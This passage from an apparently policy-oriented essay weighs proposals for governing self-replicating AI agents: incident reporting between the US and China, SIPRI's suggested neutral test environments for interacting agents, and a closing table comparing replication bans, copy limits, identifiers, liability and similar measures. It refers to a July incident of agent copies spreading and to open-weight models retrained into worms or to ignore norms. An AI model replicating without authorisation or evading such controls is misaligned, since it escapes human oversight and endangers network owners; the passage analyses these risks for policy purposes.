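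The words "its own models" could leave a gap. If somebody in Brazil turned a Chinese open-weight model into a worm that spread through American computers, China might learn of it no sooner than anyone else, and might not regard it as a Chinese incident. The two governments would need to agree to report what they find on their networks, regardless of who made the model. They may hesitate, because such a report could reveal how they monitor networks or which of their systems are vulnerable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. The governments would also need to agree in advance on what counts as an incident, because a hotline is of little use if officials have to work that out while the copies are doubling.

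Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) want governments to look for dangerous interactions between agents before something goes wrong. In a 2025 essay, they argue that agents that are safe individually may still behave badly in large groups, and that laboratories mostly test their own agents one at a time. They propose secure, neutral test environments where agents from different developers can interact. The International Telecommunication Union, the network of government AI safety institutes or the industry's Frontier Model Forum could coordinate the tests. They also suggest a "social contract" for agents, a set of norms on how agents may treat each other.

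The July incident supports the concern about groups of agents, but nearly all of the agents involved were copies of one OpenAI model, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem alone. Neutral test environments would be most useful for studying what no single company can see, such as whether one developer's agents pick up bad ideas from another's. Norms have the same limit as identifiers. Developers can train their own agents to follow norms, but a criminal can retrain an open-weight model to ignore them.

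### The proposals compared

The table shows what each proposal could do about copies that a company runs, copies of models with public weights, and copies that spread without authorisation.

| Proposal | A company runs the copies | Weights are public | Copies spread unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unapproved replication | Enforceable, if it allows automatic scaling on the company's own hosts | Binds developers before release; hard to enforce against users | Makes launching them illegal, but removes none |
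| Identity checks for rented hardware | Add little, since the operator is known | Identify users who rent, not those who own a card | Slow down copies that pay rent; miss hijacked devices |
| Identifiers and registers | Work well | Only for users who cooperate | Make agents without identifiers easier to spot |
| Copy limits and expiry dates | Work, though nobody knows the right limit | Users can remove them | Fail, unless the chips enforce them |
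| Replication tests before release | Show how well the company must guard the weights | Could stop future releases, but not recall past ones | Reduce the supply of models that can spread |
| Strict liability and insurance | Work, up to what the company and its insurer can pay | Reach users whom victims can trace; developer's share is disputed | Pay nothing without a common fund |
| Shared incident reporting | Works if the company notices and reports | Unclear who should report | Gives other countries more time, but removes no copies |
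| Neutral tests of interacting agents | Could reveal group behaviour in advance | Useful, but users can change the agents afterwards | Help only with preparation |
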